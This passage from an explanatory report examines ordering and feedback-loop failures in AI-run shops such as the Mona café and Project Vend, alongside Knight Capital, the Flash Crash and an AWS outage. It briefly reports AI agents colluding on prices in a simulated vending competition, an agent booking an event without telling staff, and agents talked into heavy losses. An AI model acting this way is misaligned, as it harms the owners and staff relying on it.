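
Petersson's explanation is plausible, but Landymore calls it speculation, and PYMNTS doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't list what the ten orders contained. If they repeated the same items, Mona had probably lost track of them. But if it ordered cups, then lids, then bags as each need came up, it may have remembered everything and failed to combine the orders. That would be the opposite of what Amar's agents did when they batched orders for no reason. Combining Mona's orders would have saved on delivery, which cost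 about $10 each time.

### Purchases with other causes

A perfect memory for orders would not have prevented most of the purchases that made Mona famous.

| Incident | Likely cause | Would counting pending orders have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Forgotten orders, or failure to combine them | Yes, if the orders were repeats |
| Too much bread | Unclear | Possibly |
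| Bread ordered too late, emergency grocery orders | Missed deadlines | No |
| 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves | Unclear | Only if Mona bought them in several orders |
| 120 eggs | Poor knowledge of the premises | No |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes | Plain error | No |

Mona bought the canned tomatoes because fresh ones kept spoiling, but canned tomatoes are no use in a fresh sandwich. Its mistake with the eggs came from not knowing what the kitchen could cook. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

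Six thousand napkins is a less absurd quantity than it sounds. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) puts early traffic at 50 to 80 customers a day, so at one napkin each, the supply would last 75 to 120 days. That is a lot for a small café to store, but a single careless bulk purchase could explain it.

The bread supply most resembles the swings in earlier sections, with too much on some days and none on others. But bread goes stale, so little of a surplus carries over to the next day, and if the baker delivers daily, there is seldom more than one order outstanding. Forgetting that order could double a delivery but would be unlikely to cause a long swing. Missed deadlines are a simpler explanation for the days without bread. A dated list of orders and deliveries would show whether duplicate orders caused the surpluses.

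### From too much stock to too little

By June, Mona's balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The loss is weak evidence of ordering mistakes, because Qahwa World attributes most of the early spending to one-time setup costs. The $106 in wasted delivery fees was less than half a percent of the starting balance.

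Andon Labs had by then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, said Mona now double-checked the stock down to the box. But when the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

In November, the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

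A short menu and falling sales can reinforce each other, as with the sandwiches in the first section. Grzelczak said that Mona would ask why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. If the café had no buns on those occasions either, Mona was questioning customers' choices and staff effort when the cause was its own failure to keep buns in stock. But the novelty of an AI-run café would also wear off, and sales figures without order records can't show whether sales fell for that reason or because of the short menu.

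### Andon Market and Project Vend

Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Early coverage included Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentioned large unnecessary orders. A surplus of candles could come from a forgotten order or a poor guess about what people in the neighbourhood would buy, and its size alone can't show which.

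Luna checks photos of the shop floor and keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The cover can't be removed, so it is still there in the next photo. The error repeats without swinging or growing, and it wastes only the clerk's time. An agent that ordered a replacement each time it misread a photo as showing a missing item would waste money with every order.

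In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had also forgotten the staff policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

Andon Labs had begun with a smaller shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run in 2025 by a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nicknamed Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the system prompt, which said the inventory could hold about 30 of each product and told the agent not to order much more than that. This limits the size of a single order but not the total awaiting delivery, so an agent that forgot a first order of 30 could order another 30 and still follow the instruction.

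Claudius lost money, but the losses Anthropic emphasises came from pricing. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees goaded the agent into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded from this first phase that it "would not hire Claudius".

In a later trial at the offices of *The Wall Street Journal*, an agent given $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters also talked it into giving away its entire inventory. These losses came from agents giving in to customers who wanted bargains, not from delays or forgotten orders.

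Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase in its offices. During this phase, the company added customer-management software, a second machine in San Francisco, and machines in New York and London. The Decoder credits the improvement to newer models, better tools and "more bureaucracy", but adds that the agent could still be manipulated. Because Anthropic kept changing the setup, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes, let alone to better tracking of orders.

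### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulation allows repeated trials under the same conditions. In 2025, Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, introduced *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine over a long period. Every model they tested failed in some runs. The causes included misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders, and digressions from which the agent rarely recovered.

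In one kind of failure, the agent took the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine with them. The coffee-shop agent similarly crossed orders off its list on their scheduled delivery dates, even when deliveries were late.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run broke down and when the agent's context filled up. This is evidence against limited memory as a general explanation for such failures, but it doesn't rule out Hanna Petersson's explanation for Mona, which was specifically about repeat orders.

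The current version is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with delayed or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers demanding refunds. Each model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the context holds 69,000 tokens and the program trims it automatically, but the agent can keep notes and set reminders. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, roughly 900 to 1,450 times what the context holds.

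Models can evidently stay in business despite losing their context many times. The same summary lists average balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, all far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn in a year. The balances alone do not show how much of that gap comes from ordering mistakes and how much from poor prices or bad deals with suppliers.

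In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a version where models compete on the same street, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Competition changes what each machine can earn, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier scores. Opus 5 may not lead for long, since the typhoon study already used newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

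### The trouble with case reports

Nobody ran a second café in Stockholm with the same budget and either a human manager or a simple reordering rule, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss was due to the agent rather than the location, the rent or the business idea. The published stories also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because strange purchases ended up on the Hall of Shame shelf while ordinary milk deliveries attracted no attention, and the stories don't include the total number of orders Mona placed.

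Andon Labs benefits from the attention, whether its agents succeed or fail amusingly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except marketing the company. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run their businesses. PYMNTS reports that the company calls the café a controlled environment for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. But the company changed the model within months of opening, which makes the café's early and later results hard to compare.

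It is also unclear how much the agents decide alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers difficult ones to a human "Board". An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that people still had to approve any decision Luna made. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

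Staff can hide an agent's faults by correcting them. Grzelczak persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance, because they spoiled before anyone bought them. But staff can also add to an agent's errors. When Luna asks Carson to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. If the request was for a stock count, Luna has to place its next order using old figures.

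## Failures of automated trading, pricing and cloud systems

Older automated systems have left better records than Mona's café did. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, regulators can demand a firm's records, and cloud companies publish reports on their worst outages. It is often possible to work out from these records which reading misled the program, what the program did in response, and what finally stopped the loop. They don't show how well an AI agent reasons, because these systems followed fixed rules instead of consulting a language model.

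### A router that lost count of its trades

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

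The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. An order to buy 300 shares, for example, might go out as three orders for 100. A router has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops once the order is filled.

An old routing function called Power Peg used to keep this count. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code that reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg.

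Without a working count, the eighth server kept sending orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers had their shares, but it did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per customer order and 1,500 per second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and it lost over $460 million on these positions.

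The router tracked the unfilled part of each customer order but failed to count any of the trades it made. Because its trades never changed its reading, the loop was effectively cut, whereas the coffee-shop agent at least registered the arrival of the jars. The unwanted positions kept growing for as long as the program ran, though not exponentially, because one mistaken trade did not cause the next.

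Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the router. One capped the price of an order relative to the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 did. Even if it had covered them, it would not have helped much, since duplicate orders can be priced normally. Some trading groups had limits on their positions, but these did not count orders still outstanding, which is the supply-line error.

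The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered almost immediately.

That left the staff, who also had poor information. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The main monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. The account where the new positions were building up also held positions from other sources, which made it hard to see where the new ones came from.

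In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so flagged orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well. This created a second loop, in which the staff's response to the error made it larger. No automatic control halted the router, and Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes.

The SEC notes that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the failure. It also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Staff could have detected the error this way without knowing its cause, because 212 incoming orders should not produce millions of outgoing ones.

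Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes on Monday morning, losing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders. Similarly, its compliance reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

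### Two sellers and a book about flies

Knight's router did not account for the effects of its own actions. Two booksellers on Amazon had the opposite problem in 2011, because each based its price on the other's price, which its own earlier price had influenced.

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices for the next week and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

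Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays fixed. Together, the rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in each daily cycle, so it rises by nearly 27 percent a day and doubles about every three days. The factor per cycle is above 1, which is the condition for a runaway derived earlier.

On 19 April, after the spiral ended, the books cost $106.23 and $134.97. The table shows how bordeebook's price would have grown from $134.97 if both sellers had kept following their rules.

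| Days | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $135 |
| 1 | $171 |
| 2 | $217 |
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.8 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |

At this rate, the price would pass its actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on day 51, so the real increases could have begun from an ordinary price only about seven weeks before anyone stopped them.

Eisen had no access to either seller's software, but the prices fit the rules closely. At the end of his first full day of watching, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that price by the combined factor eight times gives a figure within $50 of the peak. The reason bordeebook wanted to charge more than profnath is less clear. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so its price had to cover that purchase.

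Each program read its competitor's price correctly but wrongly treated it as independent information about the market. The one-day delay in each cycle only slowed the growth. The spiral peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's program then lowered its own price by the same rule that had raised it.

A maximum price set by either seller would have stopped the spiral, but neither had one. Without a maximum, stopping it would have required profnath to undercut its competitor by at least 21.3 percent instead of 0.17 percent, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is 0.787.

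A language-model agent would probably refuse to charge a million dollars for a textbook, but it might well accept the first few increases toward that price. A rise from $135 to $171 looks ordinary, and an agent that sees only today's prices cannot tell that the same change happened yesterday.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a selling program based its trades on a reading that its own sales, and other traders' reactions to them, helped to raise. The US stock market fell 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes that afternoon, then recovered most of the loss in the next 15 minutes.

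The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the rule quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010).

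This rule is less cautious than it sounds. The program sells less when the market is quiet, but volume counts every trade, including resales of the same contract. If the fund sells one contract and five trading firms resell it in turn, the volume is six contracts, though nobody may want to keep it.

Fast trading firms bought many of the first contracts the program sold, but such firms try not to hold large positions for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the 16 busiest accounts of this type and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. From 2:41 to 2:44, fast traders sold some 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated, trading nearly 140,000 in the process. At the most frantic point, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling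 faster. According to the joint report, however, high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", meaning the market's capacity to absorb sales without a large change in price.

A simple calculation suggests how strong this loop could have been. Suppose each contract the program sells leads other firms to trade *m* more. In the next minute, the program sells contracts equal to 9 percent of this total, so each pass through the loop multiplies its extra sales by 0.09 × (1 + *m*). If *m* is 5, the factor is 0.54, which is enough to roughly double the program's selling rate compared with *m* = 0, but not enough to make it grow without limit. That would require *m* to be more than ten. It is hard to establish how many trades the program provoked and how many would have happened anyway, so the volume loop may only have made the selling faster.

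Falling prices created a more dangerous loop. Buyers withdrew as prices fell, and with fewer buyers, each further sale pushed the price down more. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. A seller who cared about the price would have slowed down, but the program had no rule for responding to price, the one reading that could have restrained it.

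The same fund had made a comparable sale within the previous year, using both human traders and several algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the rule mattered, although the market was also much calmer during the earlier sale.

### How much the selling program mattered

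Critics attacked the official account within a day. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, pointed out that the fund made less than 5 percent of all sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. It also said the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures do not contradict the regulators'.

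The low share even fits the program's rule. A program that sells 9 percent of the *previous* minute's volume falls behind whenever volume is climbing. If volume nearly doubles in a minute, its share drops to about 5 percent. The delay in the reading therefore restrained the program slightly, just as delay slowed the server runaway in an earlier section. (Some of its orders may also have failed to find a buyer at once.)

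CME Group's second point is harder to reconcile with the claim that one program caused the crash. According to the regulators, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it kept selling until 2:51. It therefore sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average up to the low point and about 7,000 a minute during the recovery. Prices rose despite the faster selling once buyers had returned, so the program's sales cannot have been enough to cause the crash without buyers already leaving the market.

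Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reached a similar conclusion in a study also called *The Flash Crash*. They examined completed trades and every change in the offers to buy and sell, to the millisecond. They found the data consistent with the official explanation that a large sale, carried out in a disruptive way, hit an already unsettled market.

Aldrich and colleagues argue mainly against a rival explanation, the accusation US authorities made in 2015 that Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London, contributed to the crash by *spoofing*. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. Sarao's alleged offers were well away from the current price. They found that imbalances among such distant offers had little or no relationship with later price movements, and they consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They can't rule out that some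 programs reacted to those offers, because nobody outside the trading firms has the programs' specifications.

Researchers also disagree about what the selling program did from second to second. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put much less pressure on prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Menkveld and Yueshen that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. Menkveld and Yueshen's article, *The Flash Crash*, gives suggestive evidence for a further cause. Traders normally buy in one market and sell in another when prices drift apart, and this trading may have broken down. A large seller in the futures market would then have had to rely on buyers in that market alone.

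### A pause of five seconds

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Many investors place *stop orders*, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and one batch of these sales can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard pauses the market when such a chain would move the price by more than a fixed amount, which was six index points at the time. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning.

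Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group credits the pause, which lasted only five seconds, a short time for a person but a long one for a trading program. The explanation is plausible because the loop depended on a constant supply of trades at falling prices, and the pause let buy orders accumulate before the next sale.

However, the pause happened only once, and there was no comparable crash without one. Aldrich and colleagues point to a change in the public price feed at nearly the same time. Trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had been reaching the feed later and later since about the time the crash started. The feed did not label these prices as late until the delay reached 90 seconds, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the figures and come back when they knew which ones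 to ignore. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. They also allow that the pause may have given the feed's problems time to clear, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

The pause also covered only one market, and a safeguard on one part of a connected system may not prevent failures in the others. Individual shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover, partly because of investors' stop orders. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40.

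### Retry storms

In computer networks, the most common source of a similar loop is the automatic retry. A program that gets no answer from a server will usually send its request again. This works well if the first request got lost. If the server is merely slow, the repeat adds to its load and slows it further, so more requests go unanswered and their senders repeat them too. Engineers call this a *retry storm*.

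Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers send it 800 new ones a second. Each failed request is retried up to three times. When the service is overloaded, it uses half its capacity on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting, so it completes only 500 useful requests a second.

In normal operation, the service handles all 800 requests a second and no customer needs to retry. If it fails completely for a minute, every customer retries three times and the load climbs to 3,200 requests a second, far more than the service can handle when it comes back.

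| Type of request | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| First attempts | 800 |
| First retries | 626 |
| Second retries | 490 |
| Third retries | 383 |
| Total load | 2,299 |
| Useful answers | 500 |

At this load, about 78 percent of requests fail, which produces exactly the number of retries in the table. The service therefore stays overloaded even though the fault is over and customer demand is no higher than before. Each second, 300 customers run out of retries without being served.

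Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of breakdown a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), and a 2022 study by Lexiang Huang and colleagues examined real incidents. The *trigger* is the event that starts the failure, here the one-minute fault, and the *sustaining effect* is what keeps it going, here the retries. Repairing the trigger does not end the failure. In the example, the operator would also have to switch off the retries, which would bring the load back to 800, or turn customers away until fewer than about 530 a second were making new requests.

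This loop differs from the coffee shop's in two ways. First, the service can remain either healthy or collapsed under the same demand, and only a large enough disturbance moves it from one state to the other. Second, the delay grows, because every repeated request makes the answers slower. The nearest parallel in the beer game is a customer who responds to late deliveries by ordering more.

As in the earlier example of a duplicated order, the sender assumes that a request has failed because no answer has arrived yet, when the server may still be working on it. Programs therefore usually wait longer before each successive retry (covered in a later section).

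### Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025

A large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, followed the same general pattern. It lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The original fault affected DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, and ended at 2:40 a.m., more than eleven and a half hours before the outage as a whole.

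The trigger was itself a failure of automation. Programs use DNS, the internet's address book, to find servers. AWS had several copies of a program that kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes how one copy fell far behind another, and the copy that was ahead deleted all the records during a clean-up. Other programs could then no longer find the database, though it was otherwise available. The article describes it as puzzling that a clean-up should delete every record, and also raises the question of why the slow copy had slowed down.

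When the database came back, EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, got worse. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager tracks EC2's physical machines by holding a *lease* on each one, and after the outage it had a great many leases to re-establish. According to Resiliency Architect, an anonymous site that summarises the incident, the manager queued this work faster than it could finish it. Jobs timed out while they waited, and the manager put them back in the queue.

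The system detected jobs that had not finished in time and started them again. As in the retry example, much of the effort went into work that would expire before it was complete, so the backlog sustained itself after the database had recovered. AWS engineers broke the loop by limiting how much new work could enter the queue (throttling).

Changes to network settings had accumulated while the DropletWorkflow Manager was stuck, and they then overwhelmed the program that distributes them. The resulting delay was two to three hours, according to Resiliency Architect. New servers were therefore running long before the network could route traffic to them.

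Because of this delay, an automatic safety measure gave misleading results. AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers, regularly test whether each server responds and direct traffic away from any that does not. *How a DNS Glitch Triggered a Global AWS Outage, an In-Depth Analysis* (2025) reports that new servers intermittently failed these tests because their network settings had not arrived. The system repeatedly removed endpoints from DNS and restored them, which disrupted connections to other AWS services.

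The tests correctly showed that a server could not be reached, but the system treated a server still waiting for its settings as broken. Removing it did not make the settings arrive any sooner and left less capacity for the remaining traffic. According to AWS's timeline, the load balancers' connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., nearly three hours after the database had recovered, and continued until 2:09 p.m.

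## Remedies tried on simulated ordering agents

Most of the evidence on how to steady a language-model ordering agent comes from Long and colleagues. In their beer games, they varied the agent's model, the wording of its goal, the data it received, its budget and its training. They compared the results with those of 12 teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The table gives the average total cost of 20-week games; the student teams averaged 3,207.

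| Model | No remedy | Reworded goal | Current demand shared | Budget cap | Shared demand and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,758 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 1,236 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

### A better model

Changing the model reduced costs the most. Costs were 70 percent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82 percent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with the older Llama 3.3 70B. With no other remedy, costs were below the students' average by 33 percent with GPT-5 mini, 35 percent with Llama 4 and 77 percent with Qwen. The largest saving, 80 percent, came from Qwen with shared demand and a budget cap, so those two remedies added only two or three percentage points.

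*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), an article for managers, suggests that the newer models did better because they often followed an order-up-to policy, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. It also reports that Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 failed to state their decisions in the required format in over a quarter of cases. The rule-breaking mentioned earlier may therefore have been mostly a formatting problem, like some of the missing orders in Amar's games.

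The prompt may exaggerate the gap between old and new models because it requires the agent to reply with only the order quantity. A reasoning model can work through the problem before it replies, but an older model has to give a number immediately.

It is also unclear which model won. The winner is Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model that does not reason before answering, in the detailed results for the 20-week games. If the detailed results are right, the best result in these games did not depend on reasoning.

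The students' average is a poor benchmark because a few teams with very high costs raised it. The median team's cost was 1,735, and seven of the eleven teams in the average had lower costs than the average GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 game. A few bad games may have raised the agents' averages too. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, whose cost reached 208,920, and this omission makes the students look better than they were. Only Qwen clearly outperformed a typical team. Its average cost in 25-week games was 1,585, almost the same as the best student team's 1,582.50.

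Long and colleagues cite Croson and Donohue, among others, as evidence that students do about as well as managers. Yet in Croson and Donohue's informal test, the logistics professionals amplified orders less than half as much as the students did. A simple formula would be harder to beat than either group. In Sterman's game, costs under an order-up-to rule were 90 percent lower than the human teams' costs, although Sterman chose the rule's settings knowing what demand would be.

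### Budget caps

A budget cap gives each agent a fixed sum for the whole game and blocks any order that exceeds what remains. The cap cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4. It also reduced Llama 4's variation between runs from 46 to 37 percent of the mean.

For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues report that a cap saved 3 percent in the 20-week games and 22 percent in the 25-week games. The extra five weeks are probably the main reason for the difference. Without a cap, they more than doubled Qwen's average cost, from 728 to 1,585, so there was much more cost for the cap to prevent. The average cost also more than doubled for the six student teams with usable totals at both points, from 2,903 at week 20 to 6,239 at week 25. But the conflicting labels mean that the two savings figures may come from different models, and the size of the cap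 is known only for the 25-week games.

In those games, an agent's total orders were capped at twice total customer demand. Customers bought 184 cases over 25 weeks, so an agent could order 368. This cap still allowed a very large mistake. An agent that ordered exactly what customers bought through week 10 would have ordered 64 cases and could still order 304 in week 11.

A cap can also be too tight, especially if demand changes after the firm sets it. Suppose a firm expects to sell four cases a week and sets the cap at twice that, or 200 cases over 25 weeks. Sales then double in week 5. The agent needs 184 cases to match sales and 12 more to expand a three-week supply line from 12 cases to 24 without running down its stock. That leaves four cases under the cap, so the agent has almost no room to build a larger reserve or recover from a mistake. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by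 basing the cap on the demand they were about to simulate, but a real firm cannot know its future demand.

The cap may also have led the agents to pace their spending. The prompt has a slot for budget information, so they probably knew how much they could spend. Comparing this cap with one the agents could not see would show how much of the saving came from blocking large orders.

Long and colleagues suggest two other limits, a maximum order size and a ban on new orders once stock passes a threshold. The threshold should apply to the inventory position. The coffee-shop agent ordered 30 jars in week 10, when it had only 10 on the shelf but its inventory position was already at the target of 60. A limit on shelf stock would not have blocked that order.

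### Voting on each order

Long and colleagues tried to steady an agent's orders by asking it the same question many times for every order and using the most common answer, first with 10 replies and then with 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median reply made little difference. These results suggest that the random choice of words was not the only cause of the erratic orders.

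Voting removes only errors that differ from one reply to the next, and it makes an error shared by most replies more likely. Suppose the right order is 8 cases, but a model that tends to overlook its supply line answers 20 in 60 percent of its replies and 8 in the rest. A vote of 10 replies gives the order of 20 about 73 percent of the time, and a vote of 100 gives it about 98 percent of the time.

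Such a model would be consistent, though, so a shared mistake does not fully explain why the runs kept diverging. In some weeks the model may be almost equally likely to choose either of two orders, so the majority of even 100 replies can go either way. Once two runs have placed different orders, their stocks and backlogs also differ, so later votes are based on different situations.

The chain also amplifies any randomness that remains after the vote. In the mathematical model described earlier, independent errors with a variance of 1 at each stage gave the factory's orders a variance of at least 194 between runs. Averaging ten independent replies at every stage would cut that figure to about 19. The agents showed no comparable reduction, which suggests that most of their errors were not independent.

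### Training on simulated games

Long and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, to train Qwen-3 4B. In the method they used, *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the model plays a group of complete games, taking all four roles. The program scores each order by the stock and backlog costs of the company that placed it, from that week to the end of the game. It compares each score with the scores for the same role and week in the other games.

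Suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 8 onwards are 300, 400, 500 and 600 in four games, an average of 450. Training makes the week 8 orders from the first two games more likely and those from the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the games whose costs are furthest from the average. Because the score includes later costs, an order that looks harmless in week 8 but fills the warehouse in week 12 counts against the model.

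During training, customer demand was random, and its average varied between games from 5 to 20 cases a week. The test was the standard game, in which demand rises once, from 4 cases a week to 8. The results cover 30 games of 25 weeks each. The costs for the capped version are calculated from the reported percentage savings.

| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Cost of the worst run | Coefficient of variation |
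|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training and the cap made the agents about equally consistent, but training saved nearly twice as much. The trained agents never ordered 100 cases or more at once, even without the cap, and adding it helped only a little more. A firm cannot retrain a model whose parameters it cannot access, such as GPT-5 mini, so for many firms the cap is the practical choice.

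Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four stages, using only that stage's experience and costs. These agents had higher costs than untrained ones. The researchers conclude that training works only with cost information from the whole chain, because agents that each minimise their own costs do not learn to coordinate.

Both the successful and the unsuccessful training scored each order by the company's own costs, but in the successful training all four roles trained one shared model. This worked better than scoring orders by the cost of the whole chain, which the researchers also tried. If the distributor's games taught the shared model to allow for goods on the way, the retailer benefited too. Four separate models would each have to learn this from their own experience, while the ordering habits of the other three kept changing. The experiments therefore suggest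 only that firms unable to agree on a common goal might still gain from pooling their records to train one model.

The test covered one small model and one pattern of demand. It did not lengthen the delivery delays, so it is unknown whether the trained agents would stay steady if deliveries took twice as long.

### Changing the prompt

Rewording the goal had unpredictable effects. Long and colleagues replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. The new wording added almost no information, since total cost is already a weighted sum of the two, but it cut costs by 44 percent for GPT-4o mini and 33 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

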